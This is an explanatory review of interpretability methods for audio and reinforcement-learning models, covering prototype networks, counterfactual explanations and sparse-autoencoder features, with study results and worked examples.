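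To show what a prototype stands for, the researchers displayed the five training clips that match it best and drew a box around the matching part of each. For two species, they compared the boxed sounds with a published description of the birds' sounds. For the mountain chickadee, one prototype matched the whistled song, another the gurgle song, and two matched the first and second halves of the "chick-a-dee" call. The fifth responded to all three kinds of sound. For the yellow-rumped warbler, one prototype matched the most common call, two matched the same song, and one matched mostly background noise.

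An ornithologist could use the prototypes to find gaps in what the network has learned and possible errors in the labels. None of the prototypes covered the chickadee's alarm and contact calls or the warbler's flight and alarm calls, so the network will probably miss birds that make only those sounds. One of the best matches for the warbler's call came from a clip labelled as a brown creeper, a bird with no such call, which suggests that the label was wrong or incomplete. But Heinrich and colleagues did not test the prototypes with ornithologists, and the network offers no way to delete a bad prototype or add a missing call. There are almost 49,000 prototypes, so an expert could realistically check only those for the birds of one region.

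### A patch or a playable sound

A patch of spectrogram shows where a recording matches a prototype. In one clip, Heinrich and colleagues found that the robin prototype matched the robin's song but not the grosbeak's call in the middle of it. Someone listening to the clip would hear both birds and have to guess which one the prototype matched.

A patch is hard to understand for anyone who hasn't learned to read spectrograms. Heinrich and colleagues suggest converting patches to sound with an algorithm that estimates the missing phase. Since the examples come from real recordings, software could also play the original clip and filter out frequencies outside the patch. Neither method would separate two birds that sing at the same pitch and time. A patch can also be misleading because each activation in a deep layer depends on a wider area of the spectrogram than the patch it represents.

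The spectral prototypes in *A Model You Can Hear* avoid the conversion problem because they are already sounds, but they lack the detail over time needed to represent a bird call. Other work tries to make prototypes audible after they are learned. On *Medley-Solos-DB results*, a demonstration page for the PECMAE model, visitors can compare PECMAE's instrument prototypes with APNet's and with real recordings.

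### Stored states of games and cars

A prototype network can learn from a record of what a game-playing agent did at every moment, whereas a bird recording comes with no such record. ProtoX learns from 30,000 pairs of screens and actions. It doesn't need access to the agent's network or to the game, because it only has to predict the agent's actions.

Training first teaches the encoder which screens look alike, by having it place two screens close together if they occurred within a short time of each other and the agent chose the same action on both. A further layer then adjusts the distances slightly, so that screens that look different can count as similar if they require the same action. For example, a screen with a pipe ends up close to a screen with a hole because Mario has to jump over both.

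Ragodos and colleagues compared ProtoX with a black-box network trained on the same data. They measured how often each predicted the agent's action, both overall and at the moments when the agent switched to a new action. Those moments are harder to predict because the screen has barely changed.

| Game | ProtoX, all moments | Black box, all moments | ProtoX, switches | Black box, switches | Prototypes |
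|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 95% | 95% | 84% | 80% | 33 |
| Seaquest | 96% | 98% | 87% | 99% | 42 |
| Super Mario 1-1 | 93% | 99% | 94% | 97% | 17 |
| Super Mario 8-3 | 95% | 99% | 89% | 99% | 12 |

These figures were measured on screens that the agent reached, so they don't show how well ProtoX would play on its own. As with the readable models of the four gaits, the explanation describes the imitator, and the agent may have chosen its actions on a different basis.

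The problem appears in a test that Ragodos and colleagues ran on a faulty agent, which never jumped and always ran into the first enemy. ProtoX matched the moment before the collision to a screen from the start of the game, where the way was clear, and a heat map showed that the match depended mostly on the sky. The researchers concluded that the agent looked only at the sky. But ProtoX doesn't need to recognise enemies to imitate an agent that never jumps, so its reliance on the sky is weak evidence of what the agent had learned.

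A wrapper avoids this problem by using the prototypes to choose the action. *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes* (Kenny, Tucker and Shah, 2023) introduced the prototype wrapper network, or PW-Net, which keeps the trained agent's encoder and replaces its last step with a comparison to prototypes. People choose the prototypes, for example a view of a left-hand bend for "steer left". The similarities determine the action, so the explanation describes the policy that drives the car. In the paper's user study, people who saw the prototypes were better at judging when to trust the agent and did better at the task than people who saw standard explanations or none.

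Choosing states by hand is practical for a car but not for a simulated human body with 17 controls, whose state is a long list of numbers. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, automate the choice:

1. The trained agent runs in its environment while the software records its activations and actions.
2. The software sorts the activations into classes by action. If an action has several continuous values, the largest one determines the class.
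3. A small network learns to place activations of the same class close together while roughly preserving which activations were neighbours. It also learns one central point per class.
4. The recorded state nearest to each central point becomes the prototype for that class.

The second step ignores direction in most continuous tasks. Bending a knee hard and straightening it hard belong to the same class, which has only one prototype.

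The table compares average rewards. In the last column, the network learned its prototypes and its actions at the same time.

| Task | Original agent | PW-Net | Automatic choice | Learned jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Racing | 219.6 | 220.7 | 220.9 | −10.2 |
| Pong | 12.1 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 8.6 |
| Bipedal Walker | 312.3 | 308.3 | 312.1 | 197.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 214.8 | 216.4 | 218.0 | 131.0 |
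| Acrobot (swinging up a two-part pendulum) | −85.5 | −84.7 | −83.1 | not reported |
| Humanoid Standup | 74,931 | 74,980 | 75,113 | not reported |

Both wrappers roughly matched the original agent. The automatic method's lead in Pong is less certain, because Vamshi and Yang took the PW-Net result from the earlier paper and measured the others themselves. People picked the prototype states for PW-Net only in Car Racing and Pong, while simple rules chose them in the other four tasks.

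Prototypes control the agent, so they have to be chosen well. When Vamshi and Yang used ordinary cluster centres instead, the reward fell to −1.6 in Car Racing and −19.5 in Pong. Joint learning also did badly in their tests. However, *Understanding Deep RL Agent Decisions* reports that a different wrapper with learned prototypes earned as much reward as existing methods, partly because the prototypes had a better starting point.

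Vamshi and Yang also tested whether their prototypes help people predict failures. One group of 25 participants saw the prototypes for the racing car, and another 25 saw only a text saying that the car had learned from millions of simulations. Both groups then rated how safely the car would drive in 20 situations. Their ratings were similar for the ten ordinary situations, in which the car drove safely. In the other ten, new road types and red obstacles made the car fail, and the group that saw the prototypes gave lower, more accurate safety ratings.

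The benefit may have come from seeing pictures of the normal track, which made the new roads and obstacles stand out. A control group with randomly chosen pictures would have tested this. Participants also rated how well each prototype represented its action. They rated the automatically chosen prototypes as highly as the human-chosen ones for accelerating and slightly lower for the other actions.

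### Walking with ten stored postures

Ragodos and colleagues imitate a finished agent, and the wrappers keep its encoder. Akrour, Tateo and Peters (2020), in *Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning from a Mixture of Interpretable Experts*, do without both. Their policy consists of a short list of stored states, each paired with an action, and it compares the body's measurements directly with the list. For each stored state sᵢ, it computes

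wᵢ = cᵢ e^(−τ‖s − sᵢ‖²)

where s is the current state, cᵢ is a learned weight and τ sets how quickly the influence fades with distance. The average action is then

a = (w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + 1)

The 1 in the denominator stands for a default action of zero. Suppose the policy has two stored states for one joint, with actions of 0.8 and −0.4. If their values of w are 3 and 0.5, the action is (2.4 − 0.2) ÷ 4.5 = 0.49, mostly because of the first state. If the body gets into a posture unlike either stored state, the values might be 0.03 and 0.005, and the action falls to 0.02. An engineer can therefore treat a low total of w as a warning that the policy has no relevant example.

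Reinforcement learning trains the actions and weights, while a random search picks the stored states from postures the body has reached. With ten stored states, the policy learned to walk or run with three simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, the two-legged HalfCheetah and a four-legged "ant". The ant policy had 378 parameters, compared with 6,544 for a neural network. With a fourth body, a two-legged walker, the policy only learned to keep its balance, even with 40 stored states.

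Policies with short lists of states earned less reward than neural networks trained with two standard algorithms, PPO and TRPO. Those with the longest lists, of 20 or 40 states, beat PPO on five of seven tasks and TRPO on two. Akrour and colleagues prefer the short lists because they are much easier to inspect.

The hopper mainly used three of its ten states: one for pushing off, one for turning the ankle after take-off, and one for landing. HalfCheetah used four, two for pushing off and two for landing. The researchers based these descriptions on watching the movements and did not test them on other people. When they trained policies with only three or four states from the start, none learned to walk, so the unused states seem to help during learning.

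### Whether people and networks see the same likeness

A prototype explains a decision only if the viewer notices the similarity that the network used. Nauta (2023) points out in *PIP-Net* that ProtoPNet's training rewards it for finding the same prototypes in all images of a class. If dogs often appear in sunny photographs, a single prototype could stand for both the dog and the sun, which a person looking at the matching patches would have no reason to expect. PIP-Net's training aims to make the network's measure of similarity agree better with human vision.

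The chickadee prototype that responds to three different sounds has a similar problem. The network may have found something all three share, or it may have grouped them only because the same bird makes them. If an explanation showed only one example, such as the whistled song, a listener would probably assume the prototype stood for whistling. Showing five examples makes the inconsistency visible, just as it revealed that one of the warbler's prototypes matched noise.

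For agents, some of the mismatch is intended. ProtoX treats a pipe and a hole as similar because both require a jump, and a player can understand why. But the training also allows similarities that nobody can see, as long as they predict the action. Ragodos and colleagues overlay 60 matching screens so that common features stand out. This can reveal a submarine with enemies on its right, but not something that is missing from the screens. The Seaquest agent had learned to fire before enemies came into view, so some prototypes show it firing with no enemies visible.

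Akrour and colleagues don't use a learned encoder, so their distance has a fixed formula that anyone can read. But it doesn't measure similarity as a person would. It adds up differences in joint angles and speeds, so it can count two postures as close even if a foot touches the ground in only one of them. The researchers expect this distance to be unsuitable for more complex inputs such as camera images, which would need a learned distance.

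*A Model You Can Hear* offers a partial answer for sound because it compares spectra that people can also listen to. If the adjusted violin prototype sounds nothing like the recording, the listener knows the match is poor.

### Still pictures of moving things

A single frame from Pong shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. ProtoX receives several recent frames, so it can use the direction, but a viewer who sees only one of them can't. Direction matters most when the agent changes its action, since the screens before and after the change look almost the same. Similarly, a picture of a walking robot's bent knee doesn't show whether the leg is folding or pushing off.

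Akrour and colleagues solve this with short animations. They put the simulated body into the stored state and apply its associated action for five time steps, so the viewer sees both the posture and what the policy does from there. The researchers recognised the push-off and the landing from these animations.

The animations made sense only because the stored states came from actual runs. For comparison, the researchers let training adjust the stored states freely. Some of the resulting policies earned more reward, but their stored states included unnatural postures and bodies whose parts passed through each other. The animations no longer resembled the way the body ran, and the researchers couldn't work out what each state contributed.

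A physical robot can't be placed in an arbitrary state mid-stride, so an engineer could show a video of the original moment instead. A video doesn't show force, so the viewer would also need the reading from a force sensor. For example, a gripper closing on a cup looks much the same whether it presses lightly or hard.

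## Counterfactuals: a changed sound, a changed state, a changed movement

While a prototype shows what the network treats as alike, a counterfactual shows a difference that was enough to change its decision. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) writes the search for one as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, x′ the changed one, f the classifier, y′ the other answer and d a measure of distance. For a positive film review, replacing "loved" with "hated" might be enough to change the answer. A counterfactual is valid if the classifier's answer changes, and plausible if x′ could occur in practice. The formula requires validity but not plausibility.

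### Small changes to a waveform

Summing the differences between individual readings is an obvious but poor way to measure the distance between two waveforms. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of the 48,000 readings in a three-second clip, with weights that average 0.5 in size. Shifting every reading by one ten-thousandth of the maximum, in whichever direction lowers the score, reduces it by 48,000 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 2.4. That may be enough to turn "happy" into "sad", yet the added noise is far too quiet to hear under speech, so a listener learns nothing from comparing the two clips. Delaying the clip by five milliseconds is also inaudible, but it changes almost every reading by much more.

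Researchers call an input with such noise an adversarial example. *CounterFlow* (2026) describes how one image method, ACE, turns adversarial examples into counterfactuals. ACE computes the adversarial change and then passes the picture through a diffusion model, a generator trained to remove noise. The model removes patterns that real pictures don't contain, leaving a change that a person can see. Diffusion models also generate sound, so the same approach could work for recordings.

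However, a plausible counterfactual may contain more changes than were needed to change the classifier's decision, because the generator can add others. For example, actors who portray anger tend to sound both louder and shriller. A generator trained on their recordings will probably change both properties, even if the classifier relies only on loudness.

### Edits to a musical score

Counterfactuals made by editing a written score cannot rely on inaudible noise. *MUSE-Explainer* (Hilaire, Karystinaios and Widmer, 2025) edits scores to explain a network that finds cadences, the chord progressions that close a musical phrase. The method can change a note's pitch, start or length, add a note, or remove one. A note can start only when another note starts, and its length must be a standard one, such as a quarter note. A small network learns which edits to make by minimising the classifier's error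 on the desired answer plus a penalty for distance from the original score.

The researchers tried this on five Mozart piano sonatas. The method removed a cadence label in 92% to 100% of tests, depending on the settings, and needed about two edits to do so. It created a cadence label in only 8% to 32%. The researchers attribute this partly to the data, since most notes don't belong to a cadence and the network therefore tends to predict "no cadence". A musician would expect some difference anyway, because one wrong note can spoil a cadence but creating one may take several notes.

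In one example, the network had marked a cadence at the point where a suspension resolves. A suspension is a note held over from the previous chord, which clashes until it moves to a note that fits. Removing a suspended note also removed the cadence label, so a musician can infer something about the harmony the network relied on. Added notes are harder to interpret because a new note might break up a chord, or it might introduce a pitch at that moment that the network responds to for another reason.

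### Voices with a different emotion

*Towards Musically Meaningful Explanations Using Source Separation* acknowledges that playing back the evidence doesn't show which aspect of a sound mattered. A counterfactual voice could narrow this down by changing the emotion while keeping the words and the speaker the same.

In *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, Zhang and Lim (2021) built a network that identifies the emotion in a voice and generates counterfactual versions of it. They trained it on recordings of 24 actors reading fixed sentences in eight emotions. The voice generator is trained to produce a voice that stays close to the original, sounds real, and leads a classifier to predict the target emotion. Converting the new voice back should also recover the original.

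The network classified the emotion correctly in 78.5% of test clips, compared with 75.7% for a standard network. A classifier recognised the target emotion in only 30.7% of the generated voices, where guessing would give 12.5%, and recognised the actor in 60.2%. Zhang and Lim judged the generated voices too poor for a user study, so their participants heard real recordings of the same actor saying the same sentence in another emotion.

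The network can also compare two clips on six cues: shrillness, loudness, average pitch, pitch range, speaking rate and the proportion of pauses. It labels the original as higher, lower or similar on each cue. In the user study, 161 people listened to clips and named the emotion without seeing the network's prediction. Those who received both the comparison clips and the cues did significantly better than those who received no explanation (p = 0.0007). With the comparison clips alone, the improvement was not significant at the study's strict threshold of 0.005 (p = 0.016). A heat map over the words didn't help, and neither did showing all the explanations together.

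These results show that comparisons help people recognise emotions, but they are weaker evidence of whether people understood the network. An actor's angry recording is a useful reference no matter how the classifier works. The researchers also used only clips that the network had classified correctly, so participants never had to spot one of its mistakes.

Interviews with 14 other participants revealed shortcomings in the cues. Some people recognised surprise by a rising, questioning tone at the end of the sentence, which none of the six cues covers. One disagreed with the network when it labelled the speaking rates of a happy and a surprised clip as similar. Another found the neutral and calm clips too similar to be useful, and had no cues for telling them apart.

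### Newer generators and what they change

Speech generators have since become better at such changes. *Causal Prosody Mediation for Text-to-Speech* (2026) presents a system that can turn a neutral recording into happy and sad versions with the same words and voice. For one sentence, the happy version had a higher pitch and a wider pitch range, while the sad version was flatter and slower, with longer pauses. Disgust worked less well and sometimes sounded like anger, perhaps because the system controls pitch and energy but not qualities such as creakiness. The system was built to generate speech, but an analyst could run these versions through an emotion classifier and check which ones change its prediction.

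Such a test is informative only if the generator changes the intended property. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) describes a study that converted non-native Dutch speech into new voices to address bias against accents. The conversion kept the accent, so it produced more speakers with that accent rather than accent counterfactuals.

With medical speech, the goal can be to preserve one property while changing another. *Controllable Dysarthric Speech Synthesis with Patient-Specific Conditioning for Speaker-Diverse ASR Augmentation* (2026) deals with dysarthria, a speech impairment caused by poor muscle control. Each patient in the training data has only one voice, so a network can confuse the voice with the impairment. The method gives impaired speech the voices of healthy speakers, and vice versa, while trying to preserve how clearly each person articulates. The converted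 recordings serve as training data, but pairing them with the originals could also help explain a classifier. If a new voice changes the diagnosis while the articulation stays the same, the classifier is using the voice as a shortcut.

Counterfactuals for other medical signals have a longer history. *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) uses a generator to turn an abnormal heart tracing into a normal one. *Example-based Explanations with Adversarial Attacks for Respiratory Sound Analysis* (2022) left counterfactuals for breathing sounds to future work. *A systematic review of explainable artificial intelligence methods for speech-based cognitive decline* found only three studies in its field that asked medical professionals to test explanations of any kind.

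Some recent methods change words instead of sound. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that differ in one musical concept to find the layers of a music generator that handle it. *VeriSpoof* (2026) describes an audio language model that detects synthetic speech and states which part of the recording is synthetic before giving its verdict. The researchers edit this statement to "no synthesized segment" and check whether the verdict changes to "genuine". They also edit statements that shouldn't affect the verdict and check that it stays the same. Because the model was specifically trained to follow the stated location, passing this test shows that the verdict depends on the statement, but not that the statement is true of the recording.

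### Game scenes that lead to a different move

For an agent with a few possible actions, the search is much like the one for a classifier. The analyst wants a state s′, close to the current state s, in which the policy chooses a different action. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Pacman, where the player collects pills in a maze and avoids ghosts. The agent doesn't take the shortest path to a pill, either because of a ghost or because it failed to find the path. If it takes that path once the ghost is gone, the ghost was the reason.

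But an action is also a step in a longer plan. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that the definition of a counterfactual used for classifiers doesn't carry over directly, because an agent's choices also depend on its goals. For example, a delivery robot may turn left because of its destination, and changing the corridor in front of it wouldn't reveal that.

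Huber and colleagues describe the only earlier method for game images, by Olson and colleagues. Its encoder reduces the agent's activation to numbers that no longer reveal which action the agent will take. A generator rebuilds the screen from these numbers and the action probabilities, and the analyst changes the probabilities to get a different screen. People who saw the results could identify a Space Invaders agent that could not see its own laser cannon. However, the training did not directly require the new screen to make the agent take the new action.

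GANterfactual-RL uses StarGAN, an image generator that Zhang and Lim's voice generator also builds on. It sorts screens by the action the agent chose and learns to translate between the groups, as another generator might translate horses into zebras. The generator G minimises

L_adv + λ₁L_cls + λ₂‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖₁

The first term is low if the new screen looks real. The second is low if another network predicts the new action a′ for it. The third translates the new screen back to the original action a and compares the result with the original screen, which discourages unnecessary changes. The table shows how often the agent really chose the intended action when it received the new screen:

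| Agent | GANterfactual-RL | Olson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, standard rewards | 59% | 28% |
| Pacman, rewarded for eating power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, rewarded for surviving | 46% | 20% |
| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, cannot see the cannon | 53% | 17% |

Even the better method often fails. One reason may be that the second term relies on a network that only imitates the agent. Another may be that the agents normally receive four consecutive frames, but GANterfactual-RL generates only one. The researchers copied that frame four times, so the agent received a scene with no motion.

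In the user study, 81 people saw five scenes for each of the three Pacman agents and picked the objects that mattered most to that agent. On average, participants got 0.8 of the three agents right without counterfactuals, 1.18 with Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals, and 1.65 with those from GANterfactual-RL. The GANterfactual-RL group did significantly better than both other groups. But the counterfactuals didn't help people choose the better agent for scoring points or for surviving, and people were no more satisfied with them. Some complained about visual errors in the generated scenes.

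The improvement may be somewhat overstated because the researchers excluded anyone who never looked at the counterfactuals, which could not remove anyone from the group that had none. After all exclusions, 23 of the 30 participants remained in the GANterfactual-RL group and all 30 remained in the group without counterfactuals.

### Whether the agent could get there

A generated scene can look realistic even if the agent could never reach it from its current position. *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) illustrates this with a five-by-five grid on which an agent hunts a dragon. The agent can shoot the dragon only from the same row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls block some paths, and they can grow back or be rebuilt after the agent removes them. A generator can delete a tree from the picture, but the agent would have to cut it down or walk around it.

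RACCER therefore searches through sequences of actions that start from the current state. It gives each sequence a cost:

L = αR + βF + γS

R measures reachability as the number of actions. F is one minus the probability that the agent would choose these actions. S measures uncertainty as the share of simulated attempts after which the agent still doesn't choose the desired action. The weights α, β and γ set the importance of each part.

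Suppose all three weights are 1, and the question is why the agent didn't shoot. One sequence has two actions, which the agent would choose with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. If the software divides the number of actions by a maximum of 20, R is 0.1. F is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, and if the agent then shoots in nine of ten simulations, S is 0.1. The total is 0.8. Another sequence has one action, which the agent would choose with a probability of 0.1, and the agent then shoots in half of the simulations. The total is 0.05 + 0.9 + 0.5 = 1.45, so RACCER selects the longer sequence because its total is lower.

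The answer is then that the agent would shoot after taking these two steps, which is close to a forecast of what it will do anyway. This shows a situation in which the agent shoots, but that situation may differ from the current one in several ways, and the search doesn't isolate the difference that matters.

Gajcin and Dusparic compared RACCER with GANterfactual-RL on the dragon game and on Frozen Lake, another small grid game. The counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL led to the desired action in 58% of cases in the dragon game and 46% in Frozen Lake. Those from RACCER always did, because the method discards any that don't, but it found a counterfactual for only 75% and 81% of the questions, respectively. In the dragon game, 80 of the 123 unanswered questions were unavoidable because they were about an action that the trained agent would never take.

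After seeing examples with counterfactuals, 121 participants predicted an agent's next action in the dragon game. They were right 76.2% of the time with RACCER and 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL, a significant difference. When choosing which of two agents suited a given goal, they were right 53.2% of the time with RACCER and 58.6% with GANterfactual-RL. That difference was not significant, and guessing would give 50%. The study had no group without counterfactuals, so it doesn't show how much either method helped.

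### Movements with no class to flip

A small change in a continuous action, such as moving a robot arm 5.99 centimetres instead of 6, is not a different decision in the way that pressing "left" instead of "right" is. Sound generators raise a similar problem because they don't output a class. *AudioGenX* (2025), a method for explaining text-to-audio generators, masks parts of the prompt and measures how much the generated sound changes.

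Dong and colleagues judge a movement by its outcome, so their counterfactual is a similar series of actions that earns more total reward. For actions aₜ in the original and a′ₜ in the alternative, the distance is

D = Σₜ |aₜ − a′ₜ| ÷ (|aₜ| + δ)

where δ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Requiring only that the reward be higher would not be enough, because a tiny change could bring a tiny improvement. In practice, the method maximises G − λD, where G is the total reward of the alternative and λ sets how much each unit of distance costs.

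Suppose a gripper has to move forward 10 centimetres to reach a cup. It makes three moves of 6, 4 and 2 centimetres and ends up 2 centimetres too far. It loses one point of reward for every centimetre of error at the end. With λ = 1 and δ small enough to ignore, some alternatives compare as follows:

| Moves (cm) | Error at the end (cm) | Reward G | Distance D | G − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4, 2 (original) | 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
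| 5, 4, 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.17 | −1.17 |
| 4, 4, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 6, 4, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The best of these is to shorten the first move by 2 centimetres. Shortening the last move by the same amount would also reach the cup, but it counts as three times the distance because the last move was already small. If λ is above 6, the penalty for every correction exceeds its gain, so the best answer is to change nothing.

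Dividing by the original action also inflates the distance when a joint is at rest. With δ = 0.01, changing a command from 0 to 1 gives a distance of 100, while changing it from 6 to 7 gives 0.17. This would discourage counterfactuals in which a resting joint starts to move, even if an engineer would suggest that change.

A policy runs in a closed loop, so Dong and colleagues train a new one in a simulator to maximize G − λD. The new policy chooses every later action in response to the new situation. An analyst can also set in advance what the policy does in certain states. In their example, a controller gives a simulated diabetes patient insulin every three minutes for an hour and earns a reward of 12.8. The best of three alternatives earns 13.7 at a distance of 1.13, and follows the rule that it must inject 0.03 units whenever the patient's blood sugar falls below 100 milligrams per decilitre.

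The method also worked in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a policy controls a spacecraft's engines. It found a better sequence for 81% of the test sequences, compared with 61% for rerunning the original policy. There were only 12 test sequences, and the original policy had trained for just 3,000 steps, which probably left a lot of room for improvement. Requiring engine commands of zero whenever the craft had little or no sideways drift lowered the figure to 31%.

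A better sequence of actions shows what the policy should have done, but not why it did something else. In the gripper example, the counterfactual shows that the first move was too long. The policy may have estimated the distance to the cup wrongly, or it may have repeated a movement from training. To find out which, an analyst would have to change what the policy observes, for example by moving the cup 2 centimetres closer, and check whether the first move becomes shorter. The analyst would also have to decide in advance how large a change in the movement counts as a different decision.

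### How far the tests reach

Most of this evidence comes from small simulated worlds. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) write that researchers have applied counterfactuals for policies only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. Their own test uses a larger simulation, in which a policy moves rental bikes between five stations based on 38 measurements, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station.

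They applied GANterfactual-RL and three versions of RACCER to 100 decisions. One version of RACCER looks for a change in the agent's past actions rather than its future ones, which suits questions about what should have happened earlier. All four methods found a counterfactual for 99% of the decisions. The researchers called a counterfactual plausible if it met three conditions, one being that no station holds more bikes than it has room for. All counterfactuals from RACCER passed, as expected, since it visits only states the simulator can produce. GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals passed 82% of the time. They changed 69% of the measurements on average, which is a lot for explanations meant to show a minimal change. Those from the original version of RACCER changed 31%.

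GANterfactual-RL took more than half a day to train but then produced each counterfactual in under a millisecond. The versions of RACCER needed no training but took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes per counterfactual. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped people.

RACCER's search is also hard to run on a physical robot, because it tries many action sequences from the same starting state. This required adding a function to the bike simulator that restores an earlier state, and a real kitchen cannot be restored this way after a robot spills a cup of coffee. An engineer could run the search in a simulation of the kitchen, but the result would depend on how accurately the simulation models friction and contact. It is more practical to move the cup by hand and run the robot again, or to change the written instruction if the policy is a VLA.

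### Differences without a name

A counterfactual can show a difference that nobody has a word for. Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, see this as an advantage for medical images, where texture and structure often carry the relevant information. The same could apply to sound. If a generator makes a voice creaky and an emotion classifier changes its answer from "anger" to "disgust", a listener can hear the change without knowing the term "creaky voice". Similarly, an engineer comparing two videos of a robot's step might notice a slight change in timing that no list of concepts includes.

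If the counterfactual is valid, this comparison shows that the differences together were enough to change one decision. It does not show which of them mattered, because the creaky voice may also be slower. An analyst can test whether speed mattered by restoring the original speed and running the classifier again. The comparison also does not show whether creakiness would change the answer for other speakers. To test that, the analyst has to make the same change to many recordings, specifying it with either a word or a generator setting.

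Written cues may help even people who only listen. In Zhang and Lim's interviews, some participants found the comparison clips intuitive and the written cues too abstract. But in the larger study, the clips produced a clear improvement only when the cues accompanied them, and one participant said the cues helped them decide which vocal qualities to listen for.

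## Features discovered inside audio models and named afterwards

A counterfactual explains one recording at a time, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) splits a model's activations into features that recur across thousands of recordings. People can then compare the recordings that share a feature and try to name it.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) applied this to small versions of two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT. Whisper transcribes speech. HuBERT learned to predict masked stretches of English speech, and engineers use its activations as input for other systems. The researchers trained a separate SAE on each of the 12 encoder layers in each model, which turn sound into activations. They used about 2,800 hours of audio, roughly 40% speech, 45% music and 15% other sounds. Both models produce an activation of 768 numbers for every 20-millisecond frame. The SAE rewrites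 it using a dictionary of 6,144 features, of which about 50 are active at a time.

### From an activation to a name

Suppose one of these features responds to birdsong, but nobody knows this yet. The researchers' tools can find a name in four steps:

1. Software runs a collection of recordings through the model and ranks them by how strongly they activate the feature. A person listens to the top clips.
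2. The software cuts out one second of spectrogram around each active frame and averages these pictures. A recurring pattern stands out, while the background blurs.
3. The software joins the active frames into two-second chunks, and a captioning model describes each chunk.
4. A language model merges the captions into one description.

The resulting descriptions include "birds chirping", "ringing alarms" and "guitar playing". In the averaged spectrogram for one HuBERT feature, most of the energy came after the moment of activation, while for another feature most of it came before. The researchers concluded that these features mark where speech starts and where it stops.

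The choice of clips affects the name. Faisal, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *AR&D*, studied Qwen2-Audio, an audio language model. They ranked clips by

r = μ × c

where μ is the feature's average activation over the clip and c is the share of the clip in which it is active. If the values at four moments are 0, 0, 8 and 0, the score is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5. If they are 2, 1, 2 and 1, it is 1.5 × 1 = 1.5. The average alone would favour the first clip, where the feature responded only to a brief sound. Ranking by r produced names that matched the labels of a sound collection better (an F1 score of 0.60, where 1 is perfect) than ranking by the average (0.42) or the share (0.45).

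Experts listened to the top clips for 50 features and rated the names 4.29 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.13 for names given to the model's original neurons. However, the pipeline had selected the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike, and the experts judged each name only on the kind of clips it came from.

Automatic descriptions of single neurons in audio networks began with *AND* (Wu, Lin and Weng, 2024). It separately summarises captions of the clips that activate a neuron most and those that activate it least, then deletes anything that appears in both summaries. For example, it removes "clear sound" if all the clips are free of noise. The researchers rated the summaries for 120 neurons themselves, at 3.49 out of 5. They had first tried online workers, but the workers' descriptions of the clips were unsatisfactory, probably because it is hard to describe what a group of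 sounds has in common.

### What a captioning model can name

A captioning model can only give the kinds of description it has learned, so a label may reflect the model's training more than the feature. In Aparin and colleagues' study, the captioning model was trained mostly on music and sound effects, so it described a feature that responds to the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking". The audio chunks given to the model are also unlike ordinary recordings, since two seconds may consist of up to 100 separate frames. For a feature that responds to a vowel, the chunks contain many voices making the same isolated sound, which the model can mistake for a conversation.

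Other sources of names, such as phoneme timings, give more precise results. The researchers used software to mark when each phoneme, or speech sound, occurs in a recording. They named a feature after a phoneme if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the feature was active. In 92% of test frames for Whisper and 89% for HuBERT, at least one active feature was named after the right phoneme. This is a lenient test, because dozens of features are active in each frame and only one has to be right.

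Machine-written labels can also be this precise. *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports labels such as "voiceless velar plosive /k/" for features of a speech generator. On examples not used for naming, this label had a detection score of 1.0, and "the sound of human laughter" scored 0.75. Overall, labels for sound features did better than chance but worse than labels for features that respond to text. So the problem with "ba" was at least partly the captioning model, and the feature itself may have had a precise meaning.

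*Discovering Interpretable Acoustic Features in Autoregressive Voice-Cloning TTS Models* (2026) proposes testing whether the clips that activate a feature have something in common, whether the feature's label can be used to predict which new clips will activate it, and whether repeating the process gives a similar label. As controls, the researchers swap labels between features and use random clips. They also had people check how well the labels fit some of the features. The label "A man is speaking" would probably fail the prediction test for the "ba" feature, because it also fits many clips that don't activate that feature. An audio language model writes the labels, so a property it cannot detect may never get a good one.

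### One concept, many features

If an SAE finds real parts of a model's computation, training it again from a different random start should produce much the same features. Aparin and colleagues counted two features as a match if the frames that activate both make up more than half of the frames that activate either. For example, if one feature is active in 100 frames, another in 120, and both in 80, the overlap is 80 ÷ 140 = 0.57, which is a match. The table shows the share of HuBERT's 6,144 features that had a match:

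| Comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second random start, speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Second random start, everyday sounds | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Second random start, music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |
| Whisper's features, speech | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% | 3% |

According to the paper's summary, over 50% of features recur, but among these layers this is true only of layer 10 on speech and music, and layer 12 on speech. Features that never activate in the test recordings can't match anything, which lowers all the percentages. The researchers compared random starts only for HuBERT.

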